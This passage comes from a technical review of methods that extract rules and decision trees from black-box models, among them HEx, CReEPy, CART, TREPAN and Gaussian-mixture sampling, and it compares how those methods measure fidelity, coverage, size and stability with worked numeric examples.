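| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.09 | −1.11 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 2 |

HEx and GridREx have identical scores throughout and differ only on data set 5, where HEx uses one rule instead of two. A single rule is one linear formula for the whole input space, so ordinary linear regression on the black box's outputs would presumably have done as well. On data set 6, all the surrogates fail, although the black box is almost perfect.

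All the methods covered every test input, so these experiments don't test the default rule, which is HEx's main advantage over GridREx. The negative scores are also puzzling, because a rule that predicts the average of its box can't score below 0 on the points it was fitted to. A score of −1.44 suggests that the test inputs were distributed differently from those points, perhaps because random queries had shifted the averages away from the real records.

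The data set numbering also seems to have changed since 2022. In the earlier experiments, the black box for data set 5 had an R² of 0.28, and none of the black boxes here scores nearly as low. So we can't conclude that GridREx has since solved data set 4.

HEx also works on classifiers. On the Adult data, which record whether 48,842 people earn more than $50,000 a year, it extracted two rules from each of three black boxes. The published example predicts a high income if education level is above 13 on the data's numerical scale, and a low income otherwise. These rules had an F1 score of 0.66 against the true labels (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). CART trees scored between 0.60 and 0.65 with two leaves and reached 0.67 with three. The HEx example is a single cut on one input, which a two-leaf tree can also express, so HEx's advantage over the two-leaf trees comes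 from where each method put the cut, not from nesting.

### Clusters instead of slices: CReEPy

All of these grids use equal slices, as GridEx does, and the boundaries can fall in unhelpful places. CReEPy instead finds clusters in the training data and draws a box around each one. Like HEx, it nests the boxes, lists the innermost first, and can put either a constant or a linear formula in each. A companion procedure, CRASH, chooses CReEPy's settings.

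Sabbatini and Calegari compared CReEPy with GridREx on the StairwAI data in 2024. On data sets 2 and 6, CReEPy needed two rules instead of five and had nearly the same MAE (3.3 against 3.2 on data set 2, and 0.7 for both methods on data set 6). On data set 3 it used three rules instead of four, but its MAE was 7.9 against 6.6. CReEPy also did badly on data set 4, with an MAE of 26.8 compared with 24.6 for GridREx and 25.1 for a CART tree with four leaves, so equal slices can't be the only reason GridREx failed there.

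CReEPy's rules for the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, show how much a nested list depends on its order. One version has three rules:

- if the petal length is between 4.75 and 6.90 cm, predict virginica;
- if it is between 2.90 and 6.90 cm, predict versicolor;
- if it is between 1.10 and 6.90 cm, predict setosa.

The list works well when read from top to bottom, but the last rule on its own would label nearly every iris a setosa. Sabbatini and Calegari plan to look for a way to turn such lists into rules that hold in any order without making them much longer.

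### Running the methods, and recent work

PSyKE, the Python library mentioned earlier, includes ITER, GridEx, GridREx, HEx and CReEPy, as well as CART and TREPAN, according to Sabbatini's *A Fairness-Oriented Visual Extension for the PSyKE Platform* (January 2026). It writes the rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, so that other software can run them. Outsiders can use the library to check the published comparisons, nearly all of which come from the group that designed the methods.

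Sabbatini's paper adds a chart that shows what share of each group of people each rule applies to. For example, the chart would show whether a rule that refuses loans covers a far larger share of women than of men. The user has to specify the groups.

In *Fairness-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Symbolic Knowledge Extractors* (August 2026), Sabbatini and Calegari presented versions of CART, ITER, GridEx and CReEPy that never use inputs the user has marked as sensitive. They tested these versions only on classifiers. Changing a person's recorded sex changed the prediction of one black box trained on the Adult data in 46% of cases, but never changed the prediction of the rules from the new version of CART.

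Such rules may be a fairer replacement for the black box, but they are a misleading explanation of it because they do not show its dependence on sex. Sabbatini and Calegari acknowledge that the rules may be less faithful to the black box. An auditor looking for discrimination should use the ordinary versions, which can include the sensitive input in a rule.

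## Building a decision tree from the model's answers

A decision tree avoids the main weakness of a grid, because it cuts one variable at a time and can put each cut anywhere. The simplest way to build one is to run an ordinary tree learner on a set of queries, with the black box's outputs as the targets. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this oracle coaching. More elaborate methods, such as TREPAN, draw new queries while the tree grows.

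### CART on recorded outputs

CART looks for the cut that most reduces the variance of the outputs. Suppose a node (a part of the input space that the tree may still divide) contains n queries whose outputs have variance V. A cut sends n_L of them to the left and n_R to the right. It reduces the variance by

Δ = V − (n_L/n)·V_L − (n_R/n)·V_R = (n_L/n)·(n_R/n)·(m_L − m_R)²,

where V_L and V_R are the variances on the two sides and m_L and m_R are the average outputs. The second form shows that a good cut makes two sizeable groups with very different averages. CART tries every variable and every position between two neighbouring values, makes the cut with the largest Δ, and repeats the search on both sides. The parts that it leaves undivided are the leaves, and each predicts its average output.

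With uniform queries, the example model's answers have a variance of 10.33. Cutting x1 at any position t gives two averages that differ by 2, which reduces the variance by 4·t·(1 − t). The largest reduction is 1, at t = 0.5. Cutting x2 at 0.5 gives averages of 2 and 8 and reduces the variance by ½ · ½ · 6² = 9. Cutting x2 at 0.4 would give averages of 2 and 7 and reduce the variance by only 0.4 · 0.6 · 5² = 6.

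CART therefore cuts x2 at 0.5 first. Only the ramp along x1 is left in each half, with a variance of 1.33, and cutting x1 at 0.5 lowers that to 0.33. These cuts give the four rules that predict 1, 3, 7 and 9, with an R² of 0.97. CART finds them without relevance scores or a preset number of slices.

The ramp never becomes flat, so CART could keep cutting indefinitely, but the cuts remove less and less variance. The first removes 9 units, the next two remove 0.5 each, and the four after that remove 0.06 each. If every cut has to remove at least 1% of the total variance, or 0.10, the tree stops at four leaves. Other common limits are a maximum depth, a maximum number of leaves, or a minimum number of queries per leaf. The original CART instead grows a large tree and then prunes it.

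When a tree learns from ordinary data, these limits mainly stop it from fitting noise. The model's answers to queries normally contain no noise, so here the limit mostly depends on how much someone is willing to read. Stopping rules based on statistical tests also become less effective when queries are plentiful. CTree, another tree learner in the comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues, stops when no input has a significant association with the outputs in a node. With enough queries, even a negligible slope is significant, so the tree keeps growing.

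### A free cut against a fixed grid

The example has favored grids so far, because the jump lies at x2 = 0.5, exactly where a grid with two slices cuts. Suppose the jump lies at x2 = 0.6 instead. It then contributes 6² · 0.6 · 0.4 = 8.64 to the variance, and the ramp still contributes 1.33, for a total of 9.97.

A 2-by-2 grid still cuts both inputs at 0.5. The two lower boxes contain only the ramp, with a variance of 0.33. In the two upper boxes, 20% of inputs lie below the jump and 80% above it, which adds 6² · 0.2 · 0.8 = 5.76 and brings the variance to 6.09. The average over the four boxes is 3.21, so

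R² = 1 − 3.21/9.97 = 0.68.

CART makes its first cut at 0.6, which removes the whole 8.64, and then cuts x1 at 0.5 on both sides. Each of its four leaves has a variance of 0.33, so

R² = 1 − 0.33/9.97 = 0.97.

GridEx can recover by cutting the upper boxes again, but that takes more rules. The table assumes two slices per input in every round and a θ of 1.0.

| Surrogate | Rules | Fidelity R² |
|---|---|---|
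| Grid, one round | 4 | 0.68 |
| Grid, two rounds | 8 | 0.76 |
| Grid, three rounds | 16 | 0.90 |
| CART, one cut | 2 | 0.87 |
| CART, three cuts | 4 | 0.97 |

Repeated halving puts cuts at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, which get closer to 0.6 without reaching it. Dividing each input into five slices would put a cut exactly at 0.6, and after merging, GridEx would need only four rules, with an R² of 0.96. But the user would have to know to choose five.

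CART can also miss inputs that matter, because it judges each cut only by its immediate effect. Take the model from the discussion of GridEx's relevance scores, which outputs x3, plus 6 when exactly one of x1 and x2 exceeds 0.5. A cut on x1 leaves the same average output on both sides, so its Δ is 0, and the same is true of x2. A cut on x3 removes only 0.06 of the 9.08 units of variance, but that is more than 0, so CART cuts x3. The same happens in each half. With exact averages, CART would cut only x3, however large the tree, and its R² would never exceed 0.01. A grid with two slices per input and a θ of 0.5 reaches 0.99 with four rules, because it cuts all the inputs at once, whether or not each cut helps on its own.

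With a finite number of queries, the averages can differ by chance, which may lead CART to cut x1 or x2. The other input can then become useful, so a smaller sample can produce the better tree for this model.

### TREPAN: new queries for every cut

Because a tree divides its data at every cut, its lower nodes have little to learn from. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dealt with this by going back to the network for more answers at each node. TREPAN works roughly like this:

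1. Run the training inputs through the network, record its answers, and start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a cut could improve fidelity most.
3. If too few training inputs reach that leaf, draw new queries that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it, until there are enough in total (at least 1,000 in the 1996 experiments).
4. Find the best single condition for dividing these inputs, and try to improve it by adding further conditions.
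5. Make the cut, and check whether each new leaf needs cutting again.
6. Stop when no leaf needs cutting or the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 2, called best-first growth, splits the leaf with the highest score, which is reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that end up in the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. The order of splits matters only when the tree's size is limited. For a regressor, squared error can replace 1 − fidelity. If the tree for the example model with the jump at 0.6 can have only three leaves, there is room for one more cut after the cut on x2. Both parts then have a squared error of 1.33, but 60% of inputs reach the lower part, so its score is higher. Cutting it next gives an R² of 0.93, while cutting the upper part gives 0.91.

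The score measures how much error a leaf contains, which may be more than a cut can remove. A leaf with a large error that no single cut reduces would still go to the front of the queue.

In step 3, TREPAN draws each variable separately from the interval that the path to the leaf allows, so every input it draws reaches the leaf. Drawing inputs from the whole space and discarding those that missed the leaf would be slow. A leaf that receives one input in 1,000 would need about a million draws to collect 1,000 queries.

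Drawing each variable separately ignores correlations between them. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes a partial remedy. At each new node, TREPAN tests whether the distribution of the training inputs that reach it differs significantly from the one used higher in the tree. If it does, TREPAN draws later queries there from the new distribution.

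This works well for the two sensors that always agree. At the top of the tree, independent draws include many inputs where the sensors disagree, so a regression version of TREPAN would correctly split on x2. In the low-x2 branch, every training record also has a low x1, so the new distribution contains mostly low values of x1. The two leaves would predict about 1 and 9 instead of 2 and 8. As shown earlier, this surrogate uses the right sensor and fits real readings closely.

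### M-of-N tests and the stopping rule

Step 4 produces the M-of-N tests that Craven and Shavlik had already used in their rules. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others as long as the split improves, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. It uses a statistical test to reject additions that hardly change how the examples are divided. No feature may appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because finding queries that satisfy several overlapping tests can be very hard.

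These tests can make a tree much smaller. TREPAN needs only one node to test whether at least 5 of 10 yes/no conditions hold, while a tree that checks one condition at a time needs 462 leaves. But the reader has to check up to ten conditions at that node and count how many hold, so the number of nodes understates how complex these trees are.

TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it is confident that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same class. If all of m inputs have the same class, a standard confidence bound puts the true share of that class at m/(m + z²) or more, where z depends on the confidence required. For the share to be at least 1 − ε, m must be at least

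z²·(1 − ε)/ε.

The 1996 experiments used 95% confidence (z = 1.645) and an ε of 0.05. TREPAN therefore needed 52 inputs with identical answers to close a node, and a single different answer kept it open.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification tasks, limiting each tree to 15 internal nodes. They compared it with C4.5, a widely used tree learner that they trained on the true classes.

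| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

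TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets and had fewer nodes. The node counts somewhat understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because a single M-of-N test contains several conditions. When those conditions are counted separately, its trees were longer than C4.5's on three of the four data sets. On the promoter data, TREPAN's tree matched the true class more often than it matched the network's prediction.

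These results don't show how much the extra queries helped, since C4.5 was trained on neither the queries nor the network's answers. Craven also chose data sets on which networks beat trees, because extraction makes little sense otherwise. The experiments are mainly of historical interest now, as the networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

### From classes to numbers

To describe a regressor, TREPAN needs a new way to choose cuts and a new stopping rule. It currently chooses cuts using class counts, and stops splitting a region when the model's answers there are identical, which never happens where the output rises or falls steadily. The obvious substitutes are to choose cuts by variance reduction, as CART does, and to stop when the remaining error falls below a limit. The sampling can stay the same because it concerns only the inputs.

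ANN-DT, introduced in 1999, grows ordinary decision trees, with one condition per split, from the outputs of a network that predicts numbers. By default, it chooses the split that leaves the least variance in the two branches. A variant chooses the split variable by how strongly it affects the network's output. In principle, this can detect inputs that matter only in combination, which variance reduction misses.

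Craven instead turned a regression problem into a classification problem. The network predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, and TREPAN had to describe only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. The extracted tree had five internal nodes and was right about the direction on 60.6% of the 216 test days, compared with 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for C4.5. None of these differences was statistically significant.

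Fidelity reached about 80% with the first node and hardly improved after that. Craven attributes this to the network's predictions, most of which were so close to zero that tiny changes in the inputs turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree agreed with the network more often when the network's predictions were larger, and simulated trading based on the tree earned about as much as trading based on the network. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, even when the network's prediction was close to zero. An MAE would have shown that most of these disagreements were small, but it requires a tree that predicts numbers.

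Turning numbers into classes can also hide an input altogether. If the example model's outputs are classified by whether they exceed 5, a tree with the single cut "x2 exceeds 0.5" has a fidelity of 100%. But this tree leaves out x1, which can change the output by up to 4.

### Fresh samples from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also draw new queries at every node, but from a single distribution that they fit to the training inputs at the start. They use a mixture of Gaussians, which is a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. The variables are independent within each Gaussian, but the positions of the Gaussians preserve some of the correlation between variables.

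That structure makes it easy to sample inside a leaf. Suppose the leaf allows variable i to run from sᵢ to tᵢ, and cloud j has weight φⱼ, centre μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ. Its weight inside the leaf is proportional to

φⱼ · Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The method picks a cloud according to these weights and then draws each variable from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the leaf.

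For the two sensors, the mixture might have two equal clouds centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), with standard deviations of 0.15. The sensors are then on opposite sides of 0.5 in about 9% of queries. That is enough to identify x2 as the cause of the jump. In the leaf where x2 is at most 0.5, 95% of queries come from the lower cloud, so x1 is usually low there too, as in the real readings.

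The tree grows as in CART, except that the method estimates every cut from n new queries. The method expands the leaf whose best cut has the largest gain, whereas TREPAN expands the leaf with the most error. Building a 31-node tree with n = 1,000 takes tens of thousands of queries, which is a problem only when queries are slow or cost money.

### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues compare the extracted tree with an ideal one, the "exact greedy tree", which CART would grow if the black box's behaviour over the whole fitted distribution were known exactly instead of estimated from samples. They prove that, for classifiers and any small ε and δ, there is a number of queries n with which the two trees give the same answer on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ.

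The proof starts at the root and works down the tree. As n grows, the estimated gain of every possible cut approaches its true gain. The proof assumes that no two cuts tie for best, so the estimated best cut approaches the true one. Only a few inputs near the boundary then go to the wrong side, so the nodes below receive almost the right inputs, and the same reasoning applies to them. The proof also assumes that the distribution has a smooth, bounded density over a limited region, which is true of a Gaussian mixture once its far tails are cut off.

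The theorem removes one source of error, which is sampling, and leaves several others:

- The exact greedy tree may be a poor description of the black box. For the model in which x1 and x2 matter only in combination, it cuts nothing but x3. More queries only bring the extracted tree closer to that useless result.
- Agreement holds for inputs from the fitted mixture. If the mixture represents the real inputs badly, the theorem promises nothing about them.
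- The theorem gives no figure for n, so a user can't tell whether 1,000 queries per node are enough.

The theorem also doesn't apply to regressors as it stands. Bastani and colleagues write that their approach extends easily to numeric outputs, which is true of the algorithm. But the theorem counts inputs on which two trees give exactly the same answer, and two averages estimated from different samples are almost never exactly equal. A version for regressors would have to require only that the answers be close. A similar proof seems likely to work, but the published one covers only classes and an impurity measure designed for them.

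### How much the extra queries helped

The new method approximated the black box more closely than CART did in all four regression tests. CART learned from the black box's outputs on the training inputs alone. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Data set | Black box | Black box against true values | New method against black box | CART against black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | Random forest | 8.62 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
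| Car fuel economy | Neural network | 13.77 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Random forest | 4.47 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Neural network | 6.60 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The improvement was about 9% on the car data. On the student data, it was 38% for the forest and 16% for the network. In a control task with a continuous output, keeping a pendulum upright, the error fell from 1.66 to 0.56. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a shorter workshop paper, reports the same student-grade result for the forest with both trees limited to 31 nodes, or 16 leaves, so at least in that case the gain did not come from a larger tree.

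A better tree may still not match the neural network closely. On the student data, the tree's predictions typically differed from the network's by about 2 grade points out of 20, not much less than the network's own typical error of about 2.6.

The regression tests also don't show whether sampling anew at every node is necessary. Testing this would require giving CART the same number of queries, drawn once from the same mixture. Bastani and colleagues made a similar comparison on two classification tasks, where their method was more faithful at every tree size than an older one that discards draws outside the leaf. The advantage should be smaller for short trees, because each leaf receives plenty of queries even without new sampling.

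They also tested whether people could use the results by asking 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about a model of diabetes risk. One question asked which conditions mattered for patients on arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with an ordered rule list like those HEx and CReEPy produce.

### Formulas in the leaves, and exact trees

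A tree can predict with formulas as well as constants. SLIM, one of the 12 methods compared by Mairhöfer and colleagues, fits a formula on each side of every candidate cut and keeps the cut with the smallest combined squared error. On the example model, it needs one cut to reproduce the black box exactly, wherever the jump lies. GridREx can reproduce it exactly only if its grid happens to have a cut at the jump. SLIM's drawback is computing time, because it fits two formulas for every cut it tries.

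GUIDE saves work by choosing the variable before searching for the cut. It fits one formula to the whole node and checks where the formula predicts too much or too little. For the example model, the best single formula is 4·x1 + 9·x2 − 1.5. Its predictions are too high for every x2 between 0.25 and 0.5 and too low for every x2 between 0.5 and 0.75, while its errors show no pattern along x1. GUIDE therefore picks x2 and searches for a cut only along that variable.

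Mairhöfer and colleagues used random forests as black boxes in 11 simulated settings and on 67 real data sets. Across the regression tasks, SLIM generally matched the forest's predictions best. When a single linear formula did about as well, they preferred it because it was simpler. In the simulations with purely linear effects, GUIDE and the single formula came closest to the forest's predictions.

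The trees could have at most about ten leaves, but the measure of complexity counts only the cuts in a SLIM tree, not the formulas in its leaves. With 20 inputs, a SLIM tree with ten leaves can contain 210 coefficients. The trees also learned only from predictions on the training inputs, so the ranking might change with more queries.

Every method so far chooses its cuts one at a time. The usual reason, given in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025), is that finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. But exact algorithms have become practical for some problems. An exact search for the best tree with four leaves would find the combination of x1 and x2 that CART misses.

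Approximation is unnecessary if the black box is itself a collection of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a random forest or a set of boosted trees into a single tree with the same output for every input, using as few nodes as possible. The result therefore doesn't depend on a query distribution. But the algorithm needs access to the trees inside the black box, which makes it decompositional, and even the smallest identical tree may be far too large to read.

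Approximate trees can show where they are unreliable. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning about a classifier through a decision tree, gives each leaf a confidence equal to the estimated probability that the black box's prediction matches the leaf's. For a regressor, each leaf could have a mean absolute error (MAE) measured against the black box's predictions.

A tree can also grow while the black box is in use. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a large language model supervises a system, and a tree gradually takes over the model's decisions. The tree starts with short rules and lengthens one only when the model's answer contradicts it. It applies a rule on its own only after the model has confirmed that rule in more than one episode, and it sends all other cases to the model. This produces a short tree without artificial queries. However, when two cases conflict, the tree goes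 through the possible conditions in a fixed order and adds the first one on which the cases differ. If both sensors differed between the cases and x1 came first in the order, the new condition would be on x1, even though x2 causes the jump.

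## Measuring fidelity, coverage, size and stability

The published scores for these methods are hard to compare. ITER's R² leaves out the inputs that no rule covers, HEx's scores probably measure accuracy instead of fidelity, and few of the tests show how much the rules would change if someone repeated the extraction. A fuller evaluation has six steps:

1. Choose a query distribution, write it down, and draw fresh queries from it.
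2. Compute the MAE, the R² and the largest error against the black box, overall and for each rule.
3. Count the inputs for which no rule gives an answer, and keep them in the score.
4. Count the rules, and the conditions and coefficients in each.
5. Build the surrogate again several times with new random samples.
6. Fit the same rule learner to the true targets, without the black box.

### Three measures of error

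Fresh queries are those not used to build the surrogate or choose its settings. The query distribution must be recorded because changing it can lower R² from 0.98 to −0.77, as in the example of the two sensors.

One measure of error is not enough. The table compares three surrogates of the example model under uniform, independent inputs. The last one has the right formulas, 4·x1 and 4·x1 + 6, but its cut is at x2 = 0.53 instead of 0.5. Coarse steps can cause this error in ITER.

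| Surrogate | Rules | MAE | R² | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 2 or 8 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Predict 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Formulas, cut at 0.53 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6 |

The surrogate with formulas has the lowest MAE, but the four constants have the highest R². The formulas are exact for 97% of inputs and wrong by 6 for the other 3%, and these large errors affect R² more than MAE because R² uses squared errors. Only the last column makes it clear that someone who can tolerate an error of 1 but not of 6 should prefer the four constants.

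Scoring each rule separately shows which rules are inaccurate. In the surrogate with formulas, the upper rule has no error and the lower one has an MAE of 0.34. The worst queries all have x2 between 0.5 and 0.53, so anyone who lists them can locate the error more precisely and move the cut.

### What 1,000 queries can rule out

The largest error among the queries is only a lower limit on the largest error anywhere. But the queries do limit how common large errors can be. Suppose the surrogate's error exceeds some tolerance on a share p of the query distribution. The chance that n independent queries all miss that share is

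(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if none of 1,000 fresh queries shows an error above the tolerance, we can be 95% confident that the error exceeds the tolerance on at most about 0.3% of the distribution. For other numbers of queries, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries without a failure.

A few failures raise the limit, but it is still useful. The limit is 0.47% with one failure in 1,000 queries, 1.05% with five, and 1.7% with ten.

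The limit has several conditions:

- It holds only for the distribution that supplied the queries.
- The user must fix the tolerance and the surrogate beforehand. If someone tries 25 surrogates on the same 1,000 queries and keeps one that passes, the limit rises to about 0.6%.
- It doesn't restrict the size of the remaining errors. If the formulas above had their cut at 0.501, they would be wrong by 6 on 0.1% of inputs, and 1,000 queries would miss this 37% of the time.

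Whether 0.3% is small depends on the use. If a credit model scores a million applicants, 0.3% could be 3,000 people with badly wrong explanations.

The limit is also much weaker for a single rule. If only 20 of the 1,000 queries fall in a rule's box and all of them pass, up to 14% of that box could still exceed the tolerance. Drawing more queries inside the box, as TREPAN does when it grows a tree, tightens the limit.

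### Inputs without an answer

Dropping inputs without a prediction can make a surrogate look perfect. For the example model, a list with the single rule "if x2 is at most 0.5, predict 4·x1" has an MAE of 0 and an R² of 1 on the inputs it covers, but it gives no prediction for the other half.

A fairer evaluation reports the share of unanswered inputs and scores the surrogate on all queries, with a stated fallback for the gaps. The simplest fallback is the black box's average output, which is 5 here and gives an MAE of 1.5 and an R² of 0.5. If the surrogate comes with its own fallback, such as the nearest box or HEx's default rule, the evaluation should use that and report the error on the unanswered inputs separately, because a fallback that performs badly on 2% of inputs will hardly affect the overall score.

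### Rules, conditions and readers

The number of rules alone is a poor measure of reading effort, as the comparisons of GridEx and GridREx with trees showed. It is better to count the rules, the conditions that exclude some of the data, and the nonzero coefficients. A bound at the edge of the data excludes nothing, so one can delete it.

By this count, the exact surrogate of the example model has two rules with one condition each, and its formulas contain three numbers (a 4 in each formula and a 6 in one of them). The surrogate that predicts 1, 3, 7 or 9 has four rules with two conditions each, and four constants in total. The exact surrogate is shorter and more faithful, but the reader has to multiply to get a prediction.

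Reader experiments by Martens and colleagues and by Bastani and colleagues suggest that a model's size and format both affect how well people understand it. These results support keeping surrogates short, but they don't show how many extra rules are as hard to understand as one formula, or whether readers understand ten short rules better than four long ones.

Developers of a surrogate can run a small test of whether its intended readers can use the rules. They can give a few of these readers the rules and some inputs, ask what the black box would return and which input they would change to lower that output, and check the answers against the black box.

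### Trees that change from run to run

Two surrogates can have the same score and still explain the black box differently. When the sensors always give the same reading, a tree that cuts x1 and a tree that cuts x2 both have an R² of 0.98. Exact ties like this are rare, but near ties are common, and the variable the tree cuts then depends on the random queries. A different first cut changes the regions below it, so the rest of the tree may change too.

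Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often repeated extraction produces the same tree. For each of two medical data sets, they trained one random forest and extracted a surrogate tree from it 100 times, using 1,000 new queries each time. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same variables in the same places, even if the cut positions differed. On the mammography data, the most common tree appeared in 44 of the 100 runs. On the breast cancer data, which have 30 inputs, the most common tree appeared in only 11.

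Their remedy is to keep adding queries until a repeat would probably give the same result:

1. Grow many candidate surrogates from separate samples, and group those with the same structure.
2. Score the groups on a common set of queries, and take the best surrogate from each.
3. Estimate, for each rival, the probability that it would beat the current winner on a new set of queries.
4. If these probabilities add up to more than 5%, draw a larger set and start again, up to a maximum of 100,000 queries.

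For a single rival, the number of queries must exceed

n = 2 · z² · s² / d².

Here d is the difference in average loss between the two surrogates, s is the standard deviation of the per-query difference in loss, and z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both the original sample and the repeat have sampling error. Because d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of queries needed.

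The two sensors make a good test of the formula. Suppose they nearly always agree, so that only a share q of queries have readings on opposite sides of 0.5, and those readings lie close to 0.5. Both trees predict 1 or 9, and their predictions differ only on these queries, where the squared error is about 49 for the tree that cuts x1 and about 1 for the tree that cuts x2. So d = 48·q and s² = 48²·q·(1 − q), which gives

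n = 5.4 · (1 − q)/q.

If the sensors disagree on 10% of queries, about 50 queries are enough to tell them apart. At 1% it takes about 540, and at 0.1% about 5,400. If they never disagree, no number of queries is enough.

The table shows how often the most common structure appeared in 100 runs, first with 1,000 queries and then with the larger samples. The rule lists are ordered, and the formulas are short sums of inputs.

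| Data | Surrogate | 1,000 queries | Up to 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 21% | 94% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% |

Running a small extraction many times and keeping the most frequent result is an unreliable way to save queries. Among the mammography rule lists, the most frequent one with 1,000 queries appeared in 21% of runs, but in only 1% of runs with the larger samples. Another list rose from 19% to 94%.

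An earlier method, from *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018), compares the best cut at each node with every alternative and draws more queries until it would very probably choose the same cut again. In a simulation with five inputs, the trees agreed with a random forest about 95% of the time whether the limit was 10,000, 100,000 or a million queries per node, but all 100 runs produced the same tree only when the limit was a million.

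They also applied it to a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 respondents. The extracted tree asks at most five questions and agrees with the forest in 90% of cases. With up to 500,000 queries per cut, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree. The method did less well in the later tests by Zhou, Xu and Hooker, where it did not consistently produce the same tree for the breast cancer data.

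Fidelity scores do not reveal this instability. The journal version of *Approximation trees* (2024) reports that on real data sets, the trees became more repeatable as the query limit rose, but fidelity and accuracy stayed the same. An ordinary tree grown from a single batch of queries nine times the size of the training data was also about as faithful as the stabilised tree. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the extraction to find out whether it is stable. Twenty runs are enough to detect instability when a tree appears only 11% or 44% of the time. For each run, the evaluator should record which variables the surrogate uses, where it splits them, and how far its predictions differ from those of the other runs on a common set of queries.

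More queries make the result repeatable, but the rival tree still describes the black box as well as it did before. On the breast cancer data, 94% of the stabilised trees split first on the largest radius of the cell nuclei and the other 6% on the largest perimeter, which are nearly the same measurement for a roughly round nucleus. Someone who sees only the winning tree may conclude that the black box relies on radius and ignores perimeter. Printing the runner-up beside it, with both scores, would prevent this.

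Both methods also keep the black box fixed when choosing the tree's structure, so the stable tree might change if someone retrained the forest on slightly different records. All the tests used classifiers, but the method of Zhou, Xu and Hooker needs only an average loss, so it should work for regressors with squared error.

### One score for everything: ICE

A program that tries hundreds of settings needs some way to rank the results. Sabbatini and Calegari (2025), in *ICE*, propose a score that combines predictive performance p, the number of rules r and completeness c (their term for coverage). For regressors p can be the R², measured against either the black box or the true values. The score is a product of three parts:

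ICE = P · R · c

P = 1 / (1 + e^(5·(φ·(1 − p) − 1)))

R = 1 / (1 + e^(0.3·ρ·r − 5))

P and R are S-shaped curves between 0 and 1. The user sets φ to control how much performance matters and ρ to control how much brevity matters, and both are normally 1. A score close to 1 is good. Because the parts are multiplied, one bad part lowers the whole score.

Sabbatini and Calegari had earlier proposed FiRe, which ignores completeness, and Qs, which has no weights. ICE includes completeness and has weights, which can reverse a ranking. For example, a single rule with an accuracy of 0.75 can score above or below four rules with an accuracy of 0.95, depending on the weights. The two researchers point out that Qs always ranks the four rules higher and that no setting of FiRe reverses this order.

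The table gives the ICE of four surrogates of the example model, with R² as the measure of performance and both weights at 1.

| Surrogate | Rules | R² | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formulas | 2 | 1.00 | 0.981 |
| Predict 2 or 8 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.975 |
| Predict 5 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.495 |
| Constants in 18 equal slices | 18 | 0.998 | 0.399 |

The exact surrogate scores only 0.006 higher than one that ignores x1. The 18 rules, which are almost perfectly faithful, score lower than a single rule that always predicts 5. The same problem arises beyond this example because, at these weights, a rule that always predicts the average output has an ICE of about 0.5, and any surrogate with 17 or more rules scores less than that, however faithful it is.

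The published results show the same compression. On a wine data set, the extraction method CREAM produced a tree with four leaves and an F1 score of 0.95, while another method, ExACT, produced one with three leaves and an F1 score of 0.80, yet their ICE scores were 0.970 and 0.966. ExACT scored higher when the weight on brevity was tripled, with 0.892 against 0.795, and tripling the weight on performance instead widened CREAM's lead to 0.964 against 0.862.

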